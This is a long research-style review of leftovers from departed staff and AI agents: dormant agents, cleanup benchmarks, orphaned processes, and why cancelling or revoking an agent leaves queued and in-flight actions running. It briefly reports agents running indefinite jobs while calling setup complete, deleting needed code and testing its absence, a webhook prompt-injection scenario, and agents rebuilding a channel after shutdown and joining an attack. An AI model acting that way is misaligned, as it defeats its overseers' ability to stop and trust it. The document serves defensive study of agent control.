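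Both sides had a point. Programs do pile up after people log out, and the computer can't distinguish a forgotten one from a calculation that somebody is waiting for. The developers treated logging out as a sign that the work had ended, but for many users it wasn't. Ruth's departure is an equally poor sign that finance has finished with her report. The change was also harsher than Netflix's system, because it didn't warn users about each program and a calculation stopped halfway may have to restart from the beginning.

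### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence shows that they reduce leftovers. A remedy near the bottom may still work well.

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Measured before and after? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find idle machines, switch them off, then remove them | Unused servers fell from 34% to 8% at four facilities; Microsoft retired 7,000 | Yes, at the four facilities | Interruptions, and rare needs that nobody notices in time |
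| 2 | Expiry unless renewed | Web certificates stop working on the set date without anyone's help | No | Outages after missed renewals |
| 3 | Removal triggered by personnel records | Automatic controls closed 214 of 263 late accounts at FEMA | No | Connecting every application |
| 4 | Tools that compare use with ownership | Decathlon deleted 775 projects without complaints | No | Checking the recommendations |
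| 5 | Mark, notify and delete | Netflix deleted more than 5,000 items in a year | No | Wrong deletions when the warning reaches nobody |
| 6 | Ownership transfer | No published figures | No | Staff time in a busy week |

Only the remedy at the top has a before-and-after measurement, which comes from Koomey and Taylor's small study of idle servers. That study doesn't establish that the managers used scream tests. Microsoft's programme covers many more servers and is better evidence for scream tests, but it has no comparable before-and-after count.

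Ranking expiry second is a judgement call. We don't need a study to know that an expired certificate stops working, whereas most of the other remedies do need evidence that they work. But nobody has measured whether organisations that use expiry end up with fewer leftovers overall or mostly renew everything.

Most of this evidence concerns one-off clean-ups. Koomey and Taylor measured the four facilities again after one year, so the 8% could have risen again since. Other clean-ups stalled. The IRS said in 2023 that it was rushing to correct its list of contractors, but it had got through only 51% of the wrongly listed names by the following January, according to The Washington Times.

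Cleanup lasts only if someone keeps checking for unused resources. Microsoft's engineers at first thought of it as a one-time project that would end when they moved to the cloud. They now review their physical and cloud machines every six months, and the company credits its better understanding of what it needs with cutting computing costs by 15% to 20%, depending on the department. In one trial, a group removed 233 unneeded items and saved more than $15,000 a month, or about $64 per item. That is roughly what the furniture shop pays for its forgotten sale server, which suggests that much of the waste comes from items too cheap for anyone to deal with individually.

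The auditors at CBP made the same distinction between a clean-up and a lasting change. They closed their recommendation on excess permissions once the agency had dealt with those permissions. They kept another recommendation, on continued monitoring of access, open until CBP could show that its new alerts worked and that staff responded to them.

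## What are AI agents leaving behind already?

AI agents are sometimes left switched on after people stop needing them. They can also leave behind things they created, such as running programs, files and scheduled jobs. Security companies have counted their customers' unused agents, but researchers have barely begun to count what agents create and fail to remove.

### Agents that nobody uses

*Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the most detailed recent count, which comes from Arrakis Security, a company that sells protection for agents. Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the past 60 days, and 44% had not in 180 days.

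Some of these dormant agents may still have been needed. On a randomly chosen day, an agent that prepares a quarterly report has about a one in three chance of not having run in the past 60 days. It would always have run in the past 180 days, so the 44% is the safer estimate of how many agents nobody uses. Even that figure could include an agent that prepares the annual tax return, or one kept for emergencies.

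Arrakis benefits from an alarming result, and its customers may not be typical. They may have more agents than other companies, or manage them better, since they have paid someone to check. But the figures are based on records of when each agent last ran, so they are more reliable than a manager's guess.

Pogorelec also reports that people outside the company could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook. A webhook is a web address that starts a program when it receives a request. A signed request carries a code that proves who sent it. If the webhook doesn't check for that code, anyone who knows the address may be able to start the agent. If "dormant" here means idle for 60 days, these agents make up roughly one in five of all enabled agents.

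Suppose Malcolm's agent for the autumn sale has a webhook, so that the order system can notify it of each new order. After the sale the notifications stop, but the idle agent keeps its access to the finance database. A stranger who finds the webhook's address could send it an invented order. If the agent only copies order numbers, this might produce a wrong total. If it also reads the customer's message, the stranger could hide instructions there, and the agent might follow them using the shop's access. The stranger needs only the address to do this, whereas an intruder would have to steal a password to use Ruth's old service account.

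Some agents never do any work. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* describes "agentic chatbots", which are chat assistants that employees have connected to company systems. Among the firm's customers, 65.4% of these chatbots had not been used since they were created but still had active access. Anyone can build one without programming, so an employee might connect a chatbot to the customer database to see whether it helps, decide that it doesn't, and forget about it. Of the chatbots the firm found, 28.8% were open to everyone in the organisation.

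Token Security sells agent security too, and its web page gives neither a date nor the number of chatbots. The share that nobody has used also depends on how new the chatbots are, because one built yesterday may not have had its first user yet. Still, a chatbot that has never been used has no close equivalent among staff. If the furniture shop hired someone who never came to work, Malcolm would notice within a day, and the payroll office would eventually question the salary.

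### What companies report about removing agents

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has run several surveys about agents for companies that sell identity software. Oasis Security paid for one of them and helped write the questions, according to SecurityBrief US. That survey received 383 responses from IT and security professionals in August and September 2025. Business Wire reports that 78% of their organisations had no documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities. More than 16% didn't track the creation of new ones, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

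Managers' answers are more reliable here than on how quickly accounts close, because a manager can know whether a written policy exists. But the 78% figure covers both creating and removing identities, so we can't tell how many companies had rules for only one.

A later survey, conducted by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) in January 2026, asked about agents separately. Token Security commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Of 418 respondents, 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026) adds that 52% had a defined process for creating them, and that only 19% were highly confident that agents are fully retired when no longer needed.

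The difference between 52% and 21% is more informative than either figure alone, because the same people answered both questions and a general tendency to exaggerate would affect both answers. The difference also fits what happens with employees' access, because people complain about missing permissions but not about old ones.

In the same survey, 82% of enterprises had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year. The more dramatic headline, that 82% "have" unknown agents, misstates this result. A company that searches carefully is also more likely to discover an unknown agent than one that never looks.

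In a third survey of 285 respondents, for Strata Identity, only 21% kept a registry of active agents that let them trace actions in real time, according to *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*. All three surveys found figures of about one in five, but the figures don't confirm one another, because the first survey was about policies, the second about a removal process and the third about a registry. And a company with a policy may not follow it, as USCIS's missed deadlines showed.

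### When the person behind an agent leaves

If Ruth had set up an agent before she left, whether it kept working after her last day would depend mainly on how it got its access. Token Security's descriptions of different agents show which arrangements are common, and the last column follows from how each credential works.

| How the agent gets access | Where this is common | After an administrator disables Ruth's login |
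|---|---|---|
| Ruth's own login | Agents on an employee's computer | Stops, once open sessions end |
| A token tied to Ruth's account | Some chatbots | Usually stops when the token needs renewing |
| A key written into the agent's settings | Many chatbots | Carries on until someone cancels the key |
| Its own service account | Agents on company servers | Carries on |

About 69% of the agents that Token Security found at its customers ran on employees' own computers, where they typically use the employee's login. Most of these agents will probably stop when the employee leaves, even if colleagues still rely on them.

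Chatbots are more likely to keep working after the person who built them leaves. Of the actions they take in other systems, 51% use a key written into the chatbot's settings. If Ruth had built a chatbot like this and shared it with the whole company, her former colleagues could keep using it and whatever access she gave it. Similarly, Pogorelec reports that 19% of the agents Arrakis examined had keys in their settings that never expire.

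An agent can also make it look as if a departed employee is still working. Token Security points out that when an agent uses an employee's login, other systems record its actions as the employee's own. Suppose Ruth leaves, but her agent keeps running on a company server and the administrator forgets to disable her login. The agent signs in every night, so an inactivity rule like ICE's would never close her account.

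Nobody seems to have published a count of how many agents break and how many keep running when someone leaves a company. Many companies would struggle to produce one, because they don't know who is responsible for their agents' access. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes another Cloud Security Alliance survey, of 228 professionals. Most organisations in the survey had agents active in core systems but divided responsibility for how those agents sign in and what they can access.

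### Do agents clean up after a task?

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring how often agents clean up. It tested 18 combinations of agent software and AI model on 12 system administration jobs, such as recovering a failed server. Each combination had three attempts at each job, usually with a 30-minute limit. A program then checked the state of the machines.

| What the program checked | Checks passed | Pass rate |
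|---|---|---|
| Whether the repair worked | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Whether it would last, for example through a restart | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Whether the agent had cleaned up | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

The cleanup results come from only two of the 12 jobs. One came from a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt machine's identity no longer matched the central register and users couldn't get their data. The best attempts restored the service but left a marker showing that the incident was still open. Only one of the 54 attempts removed the marker. In the other job, the agents had to correct the settings of a program that schedules work on shared computers. The cleanup checks for that job covered leftover installation material and outdated limits, and the agents passed 188 of 432 (44%).

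The second job had eight times as many cleanup checks as the first, so it largely determines the overall 38.9% rate. Weighting the two jobs equally lowers the rate to about 23%. Gao and colleagues warn that the result shows a weakness on these tasks, not a general failure rate.

Another reason not to use either percentage as a forecast is that the incident marker and the outdated limits seem to have been part of the original problem, not things the agents created. So the test shows that agents often stop once the service is working again, but not how often they abandon their own servers or keys. All 18 combinations missed some of the cleanup in at least one attempt, including the one with the best overall score, Claude Code with the model Fable 5. We therefore can't assume that a more capable agent will finish the cleanup.

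We can learn even less about leftovers from other tests of agents. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) reviews the documents behind a number of them and finds that several, including those for SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming problems, don't specify what happens to programs still running when scoring begins. Researchers usually discard the test machine afterwards, so they have no strong reason to count abandoned programs.

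*SWE-Residual* (2026) preserves 198 of the states that agents left after attempting programming and command-line tasks, as starting points for testing other agents. The agents were built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-3.8-27B and GLM-5.3. For the command-line tasks, the saved states include programs that were still running. But the paper excludes attempts that made no lasting changes, so we can't use the 198 states to calculate how often agents leave something behind.

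Asking an agent to clean up doesn't always work. *RepoClean* (2026) put obsolete code back into software projects and instructed agents to remove it. Knight Capital left the same kind of code on its servers. In one task, the model DeepSeek kept an obsolete function and added another to go with it. In another, Kimi deleted something the program still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that it was gone.

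The researchers could check for new damage in 113 of the 200 tasks. All seven models broke something that had worked before, and together they did so in 115 runs. If every model attempted every task, that is at most about 15% of the runs that could be checked. The administrator who was afraid to delete Ruth's service account would have some reason to worry about giving the job to an agent.

### Short requests that became permanent programs

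In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues recorded agents creating leftovers of their own. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make a group of agents fail. Each agent could run commands on its own virtual machine and use email and a chat service.

One researcher asked an agent called Ash, which ran on the model Kimi K2.5, to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor whether the file became out of date. Ash started two background programs that would run forever and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash listed several problems, including that the programs would be "hard to manage/kill later". It offered to build a larger version but left the original two programs running.

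In another test, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to keep replying to each other's messages. Flux created a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. After about an hour, the agents ended their message-relaying jobs without anyone telling them to.

Ash did better when the request included a stopping point. A researcher asked it to keep checking for changed files until it found none, and it stopped after about three minutes. The request to monitor whether a file was out of date had no stopping point, and neither did Ruth's nightly job. Ash took the request literally, where a person might have asked how long to keep monitoring the file.

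Files can accumulate too. When a researcher asked two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to remember their conversations with her, each created a file and added every later exchange to it. She wasn't their owner, and they didn't tell their owner that her conversations were using up storage on the server.

These cases show that an ordinary request can produce a lasting leftover, but not how often it does, because the researchers were looking for failures and reported the ones they found. They also noted that the agents rarely created scheduled jobs unless their owner told them to, which suggests many such jobs will begin with a person's request.

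### What users of coding agents have found

Users of coding agents, which write and test software, have reported many abandoned processes (running copies of programs). The software around the AI model seems to be at fault in most of these cases.

*The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (2026) explains how this happened in OpenAI's Codex. Codex can divide a task among subagents, and each subagent started its own helper programs to connect to tools such as a web browser. When a subagent finished, Codex closed the subagent's commands but not its helpers. Each tool typically needed two helper processes, so a subagent with five tools would leave ten behind.

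One user found 1,537 orphaned helper processes and 1,319 "zombie" Codex processes, which have ended but which the computer still lists. Together they took up about 37 of the machine's 64 gigabytes of memory. In a later case, a user recovered 13.6 gigabytes by ending the processes by hand. The bug was still open on April 18, 2026, although a user had proposed an 11-line fix.

Cursor, another program for writing software with AI, had similar faults. *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user's report from May 2026, describes four tests that an agent had started. They were still running 19 to 25 hours later, even though the user had closed Cursor. Each was using about one full processor core, and Cursor's display didn't show them. A reply to the report called this a known bug.

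Cursor's helper programs also piled up. In *MCP Process Leak / Orphaned Children on Restart*, Aniket_B counted seven orphaned processes after one restart and 42 after five. Another user found more than 30 after three days, using 3 to 5 gigabytes of memory, according to *MCP server process leak*.

A user of Google's Antigravity reported in *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes* that the agent left processes running "almost every time" it ran a test. The user got the same result with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from two companies, so Antigravity itself is the most likely cause. A separate report, *[Bug] All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*, describes helper programs left behind after every conversation. Users have also reported processes left behind by Claude Code, in *Claude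 Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* (2026), and by the ChatGPT app for Mac, in *Bug Report*.

Systems that run many agents at once can have the same storage problem. *ThunderAgent* (2026) describes existing systems that give each task its own software environment and don't delete it when the task ends, so disk use rises in proportion to the number of tasks until the disk is full.

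Bug reports are better evidence of how leftover processes arise than of how common they are, because people whose computers work normally don't file them. For users with an affected version and the wrong settings, the failure rate may be close to 100%, but one software update could bring it close to zero for everyone, faster than any company could change all its employees' habits. These processes also disappear when the computer restarts, whereas a rented server or an access key would remain.

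### The rate that nobody has measured

Nobody seems to have published a general rate at which agents leave behind servers, keys, scheduled jobs or other lasting items, and any forecast depends heavily on that rate. Suppose a large company's agents create 2,000 temporary items in a year. If they remove 95% of them, 100 remain, compared with about 1,220 if they remove only 39%, the pass rate on the InfraBench cleanup checks.

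Researchers could make a basic measurement of what agents leave behind without much difficulty. They could give an agent a new cloud account, have it do 100 ordinary tasks, and list everything in the account before and after each one. They would then have to decide which items each task was supposed to leave. If Malcolm asks for a nightly copy of the orders, the job that makes the copy should stay, but a server the agent rented to test that job should not.

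They would also need to check the account again some months later, because the website Malcolm asked for becomes a leftover only when the autumn sale ends.

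## Why does stopping an AI agent not clean up after it?

Imagine the furniture shop calls off its autumn sale and Malcolm stops the agent that was preparing it. The agent's software confirms the cancellation, an administrator revokes the agent's access token, and its process disappears from the list of running programs. The next morning, an advertising company bills the shop $2,000 for an advert the agent had arranged before Malcolm stopped it.

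*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses an example with the same structure. Revoking a credential or permission means declaring it no longer valid. This mostly limits what the agent can do next, and doesn't take back what the agent has already handed to someone else.

### The message in the queue

Zhu and Wang's agent leaves a queued message and a reservation with an outside provider. With the advert filled in, the steps are:

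1. At 3 p.m. the agent asks the advertising company to hold a space. The reservation costs nothing until someone confirms it.
2. At 4 p.m. the agent puts a message in a queue, a service that stores messages until another program is ready for them. The message tells a booking program to confirm the reservation overnight.
3. At 5 p.m. Malcolm cancels the agent, and its software acknowledges the cancellation.
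4. The administrator revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process ends.
5. At midnight the booking program, which runs on another computer with its own credentials, collects the message and confirms the advert.

Nothing in this sequence malfunctioned. Malcolm had three true signals that the agent had stopped, but none of them covered the message. Even a report of no open work from one provider would have been incomplete.

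| Signal | What it proves | What it leaves open | Nearest equivalent when Ruth leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged | The software accepted the request or tried to carry it out | Whether sub-agents, queued messages and work under way will stop | Ruth agrees to stop work |
| Process ended | One program on one computer has stopped | Work it passed to other computers | Ruth leaves the building |
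| Token revoked | The service that issued the token no longer accepts it | Other tokens created with it, and work a provider accepted earlier | An administrator disables her login |
| One provider reports no open work | That provider has nothing left to do | Other providers, and messages on their way to this one | One supplier confirms that it has no orders from her |

Ruth could have caused the same surprise by ordering shelving on Thursday. It would still have arrived the following week, whatever the administrator did to her login on Friday. But the supplier would normally have sent an order confirmation that a colleague might see, whereas a queued message is visible only to someone who looks in the queue.

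An acknowledgement of a cancellation request proves little, partly because of how the standards are designed. MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which passes tasks between agents, both treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to carry out. Zhu and Wang consider this necessary because some work will already have gone too far to recall.

Even asking every provider about open work can miss a message in transit between them. Suppose the booking program has received nothing when its operator checks at 11:59. A message for the program leaves the queue at midnight, and the queue's operator finds the queue empty at 12:01. Both operators can truthfully report that nothing is pending, but the message arrives at 12:02.

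### How to tell whether an agent has really stopped

Zhu and Wang's remedy starts with the original authority, in this case the shop's permission to prepare an autumn sale. A central record marks that permission as ended, and after that nobody can use it to issue new tokens or pass authority to more sub-agents. This doesn't yet stop the booking program, because it already has the access it needs.

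Next, every provider adds a check, which Zhu and Wang call a fence, at the point where it accepts an action. The advertising company then refuses any confirmation that relies on the ended permission. If it accepted one before adding the fence, it issues a receipt so the shop knows what has already gone through.

The shop also has to account for messages in transit. Each message has its own number. The senders' list must match the receivers' list, and every message must be marked as accepted, refused or expired. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

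The system then gives one of three answers:

- "Stopped" (the paper's word is "quiescent") means that every provider has a fence and the lists account for every message and every piece of earlier work.
- "Not stopped" means that the system has found something specific, such as a message or a task, that is still open.
- "Cannot tell" means that evidence is missing. Waiting longer never turns this into "stopped".

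Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases. In the most useful ones, a separate process acknowledged that its scheduled action had been cancelled, then submitted the action anyway. With cancellation alone, the system accepted the late action in both cases. It also accepted the action when the researchers withdrew the original authority but didn't install a fence. When they withdrew the authority and installed a fence, the system refused the action in both cases. It also refused it in two harder cases, one involving a restart and the other a process with an outdated copy of the records.

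All 17 cases ended as expected. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, for example by making a message appear to be sent after the shutdown began. They had also recalculated the records' digital fingerprints to match, so the checker had to find the contradiction in the events themselves.

These results show that the program works as designed. The researchers chose the cases and set the expected outcomes, and every "action" was a harmless record on a local system. No outside provider took part, so the tests can't show how often a real shutdown would get a clear answer.

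I would be easy to overestimate that number, because the method needs cooperation from every company the agent dealt with.

If the advertising company offers no way to look up pending work, refuse it or set an expiry date, the answer has to be "cannot tell", because an outsider couldn't distinguish a company with a pending booking from one without. That answer is still useful, because Malcolm then knows to telephone the company. When an administrator disables Ruth's login, the directory shows "disabled", which gives nobody a reason to call her suppliers.

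Even a correct report that an agent has stopped doesn't mean its earlier actions have been undone. If the company accepted the confirmation before its fence was in place, the booking stands, and whether the shop must pay depends on the contract. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares the places where someone can halt a running agent, including the electricity supply, and concludes that halting it at any of them doesn't undo the effects it has already had outside its own environment. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a booking system. When someone asked it to reverse this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place.

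### Stop commands that leave work running

The agent in the advert example had at least stopped. With some software, an action the agent has begun will still finish after the screen shows that the run is over.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks (software libraries for building agents) using programs that contained no AI model. Each program started a tool, cancelled the run or let it time out while the tool was working, and then checked whether the tool's action still took place.

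The result depended on how the tool ran. Some tools run on a separate thread, which is a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. Python can't safely end a thread from outside. Other tools pause regularly, and a cancellation can take effect during a pause.

| Framework | Cancelled, tool on a separate thread | Cancelled, tool that pauses | Time limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Action still happens | Stops | Action still happens |
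| LlamaIndex Workflows | Action still happens | – | Stops |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Action still happens | Stops | Action still happens |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Action still happens | Stops | Stops, or the framework refuses to set the limit |
| CrewAI | Action still happens | – | Action happens, and only then does the time-out appear |
| LangGraph.js | – | Action still happens | Action still happens |

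LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program. The OpenAI result shows that a framework can avoid the problem by not allowing a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt.

If Malcolm pressed stop while his agent was renting a server, the server could still appear a few seconds later. It might be missing from the agent's notes, because the run ended before the agent learned that the rental had succeeded. Ruth's login has a milder version of this problem. A refund she approves at 4:59 may go through at 5:01, but she knows she approved it and can tell Malcolm.

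Khan's tests show that these failures can happen but don't measure how often. A search of the six projects' public issue reports found two clear cases of failed cancellation reported by other users, one in LangGraph and one in LlamaIndex. The damage is also limited because each failure involves only the action under way at the time.

Khan's remedy is to route every action through a separate program that rejects any from a cancelled run. It blocked every failure in the tests. Like Zhu and Wang's fence, it checks actions where they take effect, and it can't block actions that bypass it.

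*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) found a similar fault in Crewroom, a program Joshi built to run agents. Joshi started a 30-second command and interrupted it from the keyboard. Crewroom immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work in all three attempts. Crewroom then exited with the code that normally means success.

A crash cleaned up better than the stop command did. In all three attempts, when Crewroom's engine crashed, the command that was running ended too. But ending the program at the wrong moment could leave that command running and a lock file behind. A lock file marks something as in use, so a leftover one can interfere with the next run.

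A false report of this kind can also lead to more leftovers. If Malcolm restarts the agent and its history shows that the server rental was "aborted", it may rent a second server. Joshi's wording for a call interrupted by a crash, "outcome unknown, check before repeating", is safer.

These are one developer's tests of one program, and they don't show how other products behave.

### Revocations that reach only some systems

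Withdrawing a permission takes time to have any effect, because the systems that check permissions often keep their own copies. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. A notice joins the queue for sending.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving system stores it.
5. Every gateway, meaning a program that checks an agent's permission before passing its request to a tool, starts refusing requests.
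6. No forbidden action takes place during a set period of observation.

An administrator who relies on an acknowledgement is checking stage three. To test how much this matters, the researchers set up two receiving systems, each responsible for four gateways, and blocked the connection between one of them and its gateways. Both receiving systems acknowledged and stored the notice, but the four cut-off gateways kept accepting requests.

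In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 requests went through after the revocation because the researchers had assigned that many to the disconnected gateways. The test's design set this share, so it isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail. After the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused all 225 requests.

The researchers also let an agent choose its own actions on ten tasks, each attempted twice. After a revocation that reached every gateway, the agent made 31 more requests, all of which were refused. When the revocation reached only storage, 344 requests went through, and 145 changes to files or databases followed.

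Ruth's login has a similar delay, because an access token that Microsoft's directory has already issued can work for up to an hour. That delay ends by itself, but a gateway that has lost its connection may keep accepting the agent's requests until someone repairs the connection or the permission expires.

### When other agents have already used the work

Stopping an agent also leaves copies of its output in place. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated fault in a smart-home service. A planner agent gave an assistant a household device schedule that contained a wrong entry. The assistant saved the schedule in its memory and used it to control a lamp.

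When the researchers blocked the planner's output before the assistant had read it, no wrong lamp commands followed. When they blocked it 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, 13 wrong commands followed in each run, the same number as when they did not intervene. Stopping the whole team protected the lamp, but the assistant could no longer answer anyone.

Their own system, Airlock, records which agent has read what, so it can block only the actions a faulty output might have influenced. In the smart-home test, it blocked every wrong lamp command after the alert and left an unrelated agent working. One of its settings also kept the assistant available, though most of the assistant's answers still relied on the wrong schedule. Airlock did much worse with 63 agents. Its central record fell more than half a minute behind events, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided faulty actions after the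 alert.

Employees leave this kind of trace too. If Ruth put a wrong price in a spreadsheet and a colleague copied it into the catalogue, disabling her login would not correct the catalogue. The colleague might notice that the price looked odd, but a program would probably keep using it.

Zhan and colleagues also point to an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity test turned a shared software repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stopping the earlier agents had apparently left open the route they had used. *The Law of Stop* treats the repository as another place to intervene, since the agents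 were supposed to read it but not change it.

### A helper that works for two agents

Deciding what to stop is harder when agents share a sub-agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the delegation of authority among agents can branch and merge. One sub-agent may therefore have authority from several sources.

Malcolm's sale agent and the finance team's agent both use a sub-agent that looks up orders. If the administrator deletes the sub-agent along with the sale agent, the finance team loses its order figures. If he leaves the sub-agent running, it may continue work that only the sale agent had authority to request.

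Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for deciding who should lose authority. They draw the permissions as a graph, G, in which each agent is a point and each permission is an arrow, or "edge", from the one who gives it to the one who receives it. The graph starts from a trusted source, the "root", which here is the shop. Reach(G) is the set of everyone connected to the root by an unbroken path of arrows. When someone withdraws the permission e, the agents that should lose their authority are:

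reach(G) − reach(G without e)

These are the agents that had a path before the change but have none after it. At the furniture shop, the root authorises A and B, which each authorise C.

| Permission withdrawn | Still connected to the root | Loses authority |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | Nobody |
| Root to A | B, C | A |
| A to C | A, B, C | Nobody |
| B to C | A, B, C | Nobody |
| A to C and B to C together | A, B | C |

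The last row is easy for programmers to get wrong. Withdrawing either of C's permissions alone removes nobody, so software that works out each withdrawal separately from the original graph and then combines the results would leave C with its authority even though no one authorised it any longer.

Simpler methods can remove too much or too little. Removing everything below a withdrawn permission would delete C even though finance still needs it. Searching only the shop's own records could miss a helper that C had started at another company.

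Liu and colleagues replayed 25 combinations of a LangGraph workflow and an input, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent was shared, meaning it had authority from more than one source. VERA preserved the shared agent in all 320 cases where removing everything below the withdrawn permission would have cut it off. The replay shows that shared agents occur in real agent software, but not how common they are in companies.

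The rule also assumes that any one valid path is enough. If C needed approval from both sales and finance to issue refunds, losing either approval should stop the refunds. The result could also be wrong if the graph is missing a permission.

VERA determines whether C may continue, but not what happens to the work A has already given it. Zhu and Wang allow C to finish a piece of that work only if B's authority is enough by itself and the system formally approves the same work again on that basis. Anything that depends on A has to stop, because otherwise C could keep using A's authority under B's name.

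The shop had much the same problem with Ruth's service account, which her colleague's stock report still uses. It can fix this by giving the report its own account, with only the access it needs, and then deleting Ruth's.

### Ending a session and deleting an identity

An administrator can revoke an agent's session, which cancels the tokens it is using, but leave its identity in place. The identity is the agent's directory entry, which can include its owner and group memberships. Long tasks can outlast a token, so *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends a secure way to renew tokens. If the administrator cancels a token but leaves the identity and its right to renew, the agent's software may obtain another.

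Deleting the identity from every connected system, as the paper advises, prevents this. Deletion matters more for an agent than for a departing employee. Only Ruth, or someone who obtains her credentials, can use her old account, but a colleague who finds an idle agent may be able to restart it with all its old permissions.

But deletion can come too early. Zhu and Wang use "draining" for the period when nobody can issue new permissions under the old authority but earlier work may still arrive. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists four agent states, ending with "suspended" and "retired", but has no separate state for draining. An administrator could therefore mark the sale agent as retired while the booking program was still waiting to confirm the advert. Combining the two schemes gives a sequence that includes the draining period.

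| State | What the agent can do | What may remain or still happen | Ruth's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | Nothing yet | Nothing | Hired but not started |
| Active | Use its approved tools | All its current work | At work |
| Suspended | Nothing until someone restores its access | Queued messages and scheduled jobs | On leave with her login disabled |
| Draining | Get no new permissions | Actions that providers have not yet begun to refuse | Gone, with orders still on their way |
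| Stopped | Nothing under the old authority | Servers, files and bills from earlier actions | Gone, with her orders settled and her servers still running |
| Deleted | Nothing, because it has no identity | The same servers, files and bills | Removed from the directory |

In the last two rows, the servers remain because Zhu and Wang's method prevents new actions under the old authority but doesn't undo earlier ones. A scheduled job that could still act under that authority has to stop, but the rented computer it ran on can remain, and the shop will keep paying for it.

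Before deleting the agent's identity, someone therefore has to list what the agent created, and keep that list afterwards. If the administrator deletes the identity first, the server may carry only an ID number that no longer matches anything in the directory, and Malcolm will have no easy way to tell that the server belonged to the autumn sale.

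## How many leftovers should be expected from agents at scale?

Under Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, the average number of things present at once equals the average rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. If ten customers an hour enter a shop and each stays for half an hour on average, the shop will have five customers in it on average. It doesn't matter whether they arrive evenly or in groups, or whether a few stay all afternoon, as long as the averages hold steady over a long period.

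For leftovers, the law becomes:

standing leftovers = things ended per day × share not cleaned up × average days until removal

"Standing" leftovers are those that exist at any given time. Leftovers arise when an employee's job ends, or when an agent's task finishes or someone cancels it.

### Forty-one accounts and 18,000 leftovers

All the inputs below are illustrative. Suppose a large firm has 1,500 leavers a year and misses a third of their accounts, much as USCIS did, and that each missed account stays open for 30 days on average:

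- 1,500 ÷ 365 = 4.11 leavers a day
- 4.11 × 1/3 = 1.37 missed accounts a day
- 1.37 × 30 = 41 open accounts at any time

Now suppose a company's agents end 100,000 tasks a day. Only 0.1% of the tasks leave something behind, but each leftover stays for 180 days:

- 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 new leftovers a day
- 100 × 180 = 18,000 leftovers at any time

The agents fail to clean up after one in 1,000 tasks, while the firm fails after one in three departures. But agent tasks end about 24,000 times as often as employees leave, and each agent leftover lasts six times as long, so the agents' total is about 440 times as large.

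The company could get back to 41 leftovers by removing them sooner. With 100 new ones a day, each could last only 41 ÷ 100 = 0.41 days, or about 10 hours. Alternatively, it could keep the 180-day lifetime and reduce the share of tasks that leave something behind. That share would have to fall to 41 ÷ (100,000 × 180), or about 0.00023%, which is one task in roughly 440,000.

Removing leftovers within 10 hours seems much more achievable than a failure rate of one in 440,000, because a program that checks every few hours could do it. The failure rate would be hard even to confirm, since someone would have to inspect 440,000 tasks to expect to find one failure.

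| Tasks ended per day | Share that leave something | Average days until removal | Standing leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 180 | 18,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 180 | 1,800 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 180 | 180,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 30 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 7 | 70 |
| 20 | 5% | 180 | 180 |

The last row could describe the furniture shop. With 20 agent tasks a day, it would have over four times as many leftovers as the firm with 1,500 leavers a year.

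The estimate is a product of its inputs, so if one of them is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate is too. The least certain input is the share of tasks that leave something behind, because nobody has measured it for ordinary work.

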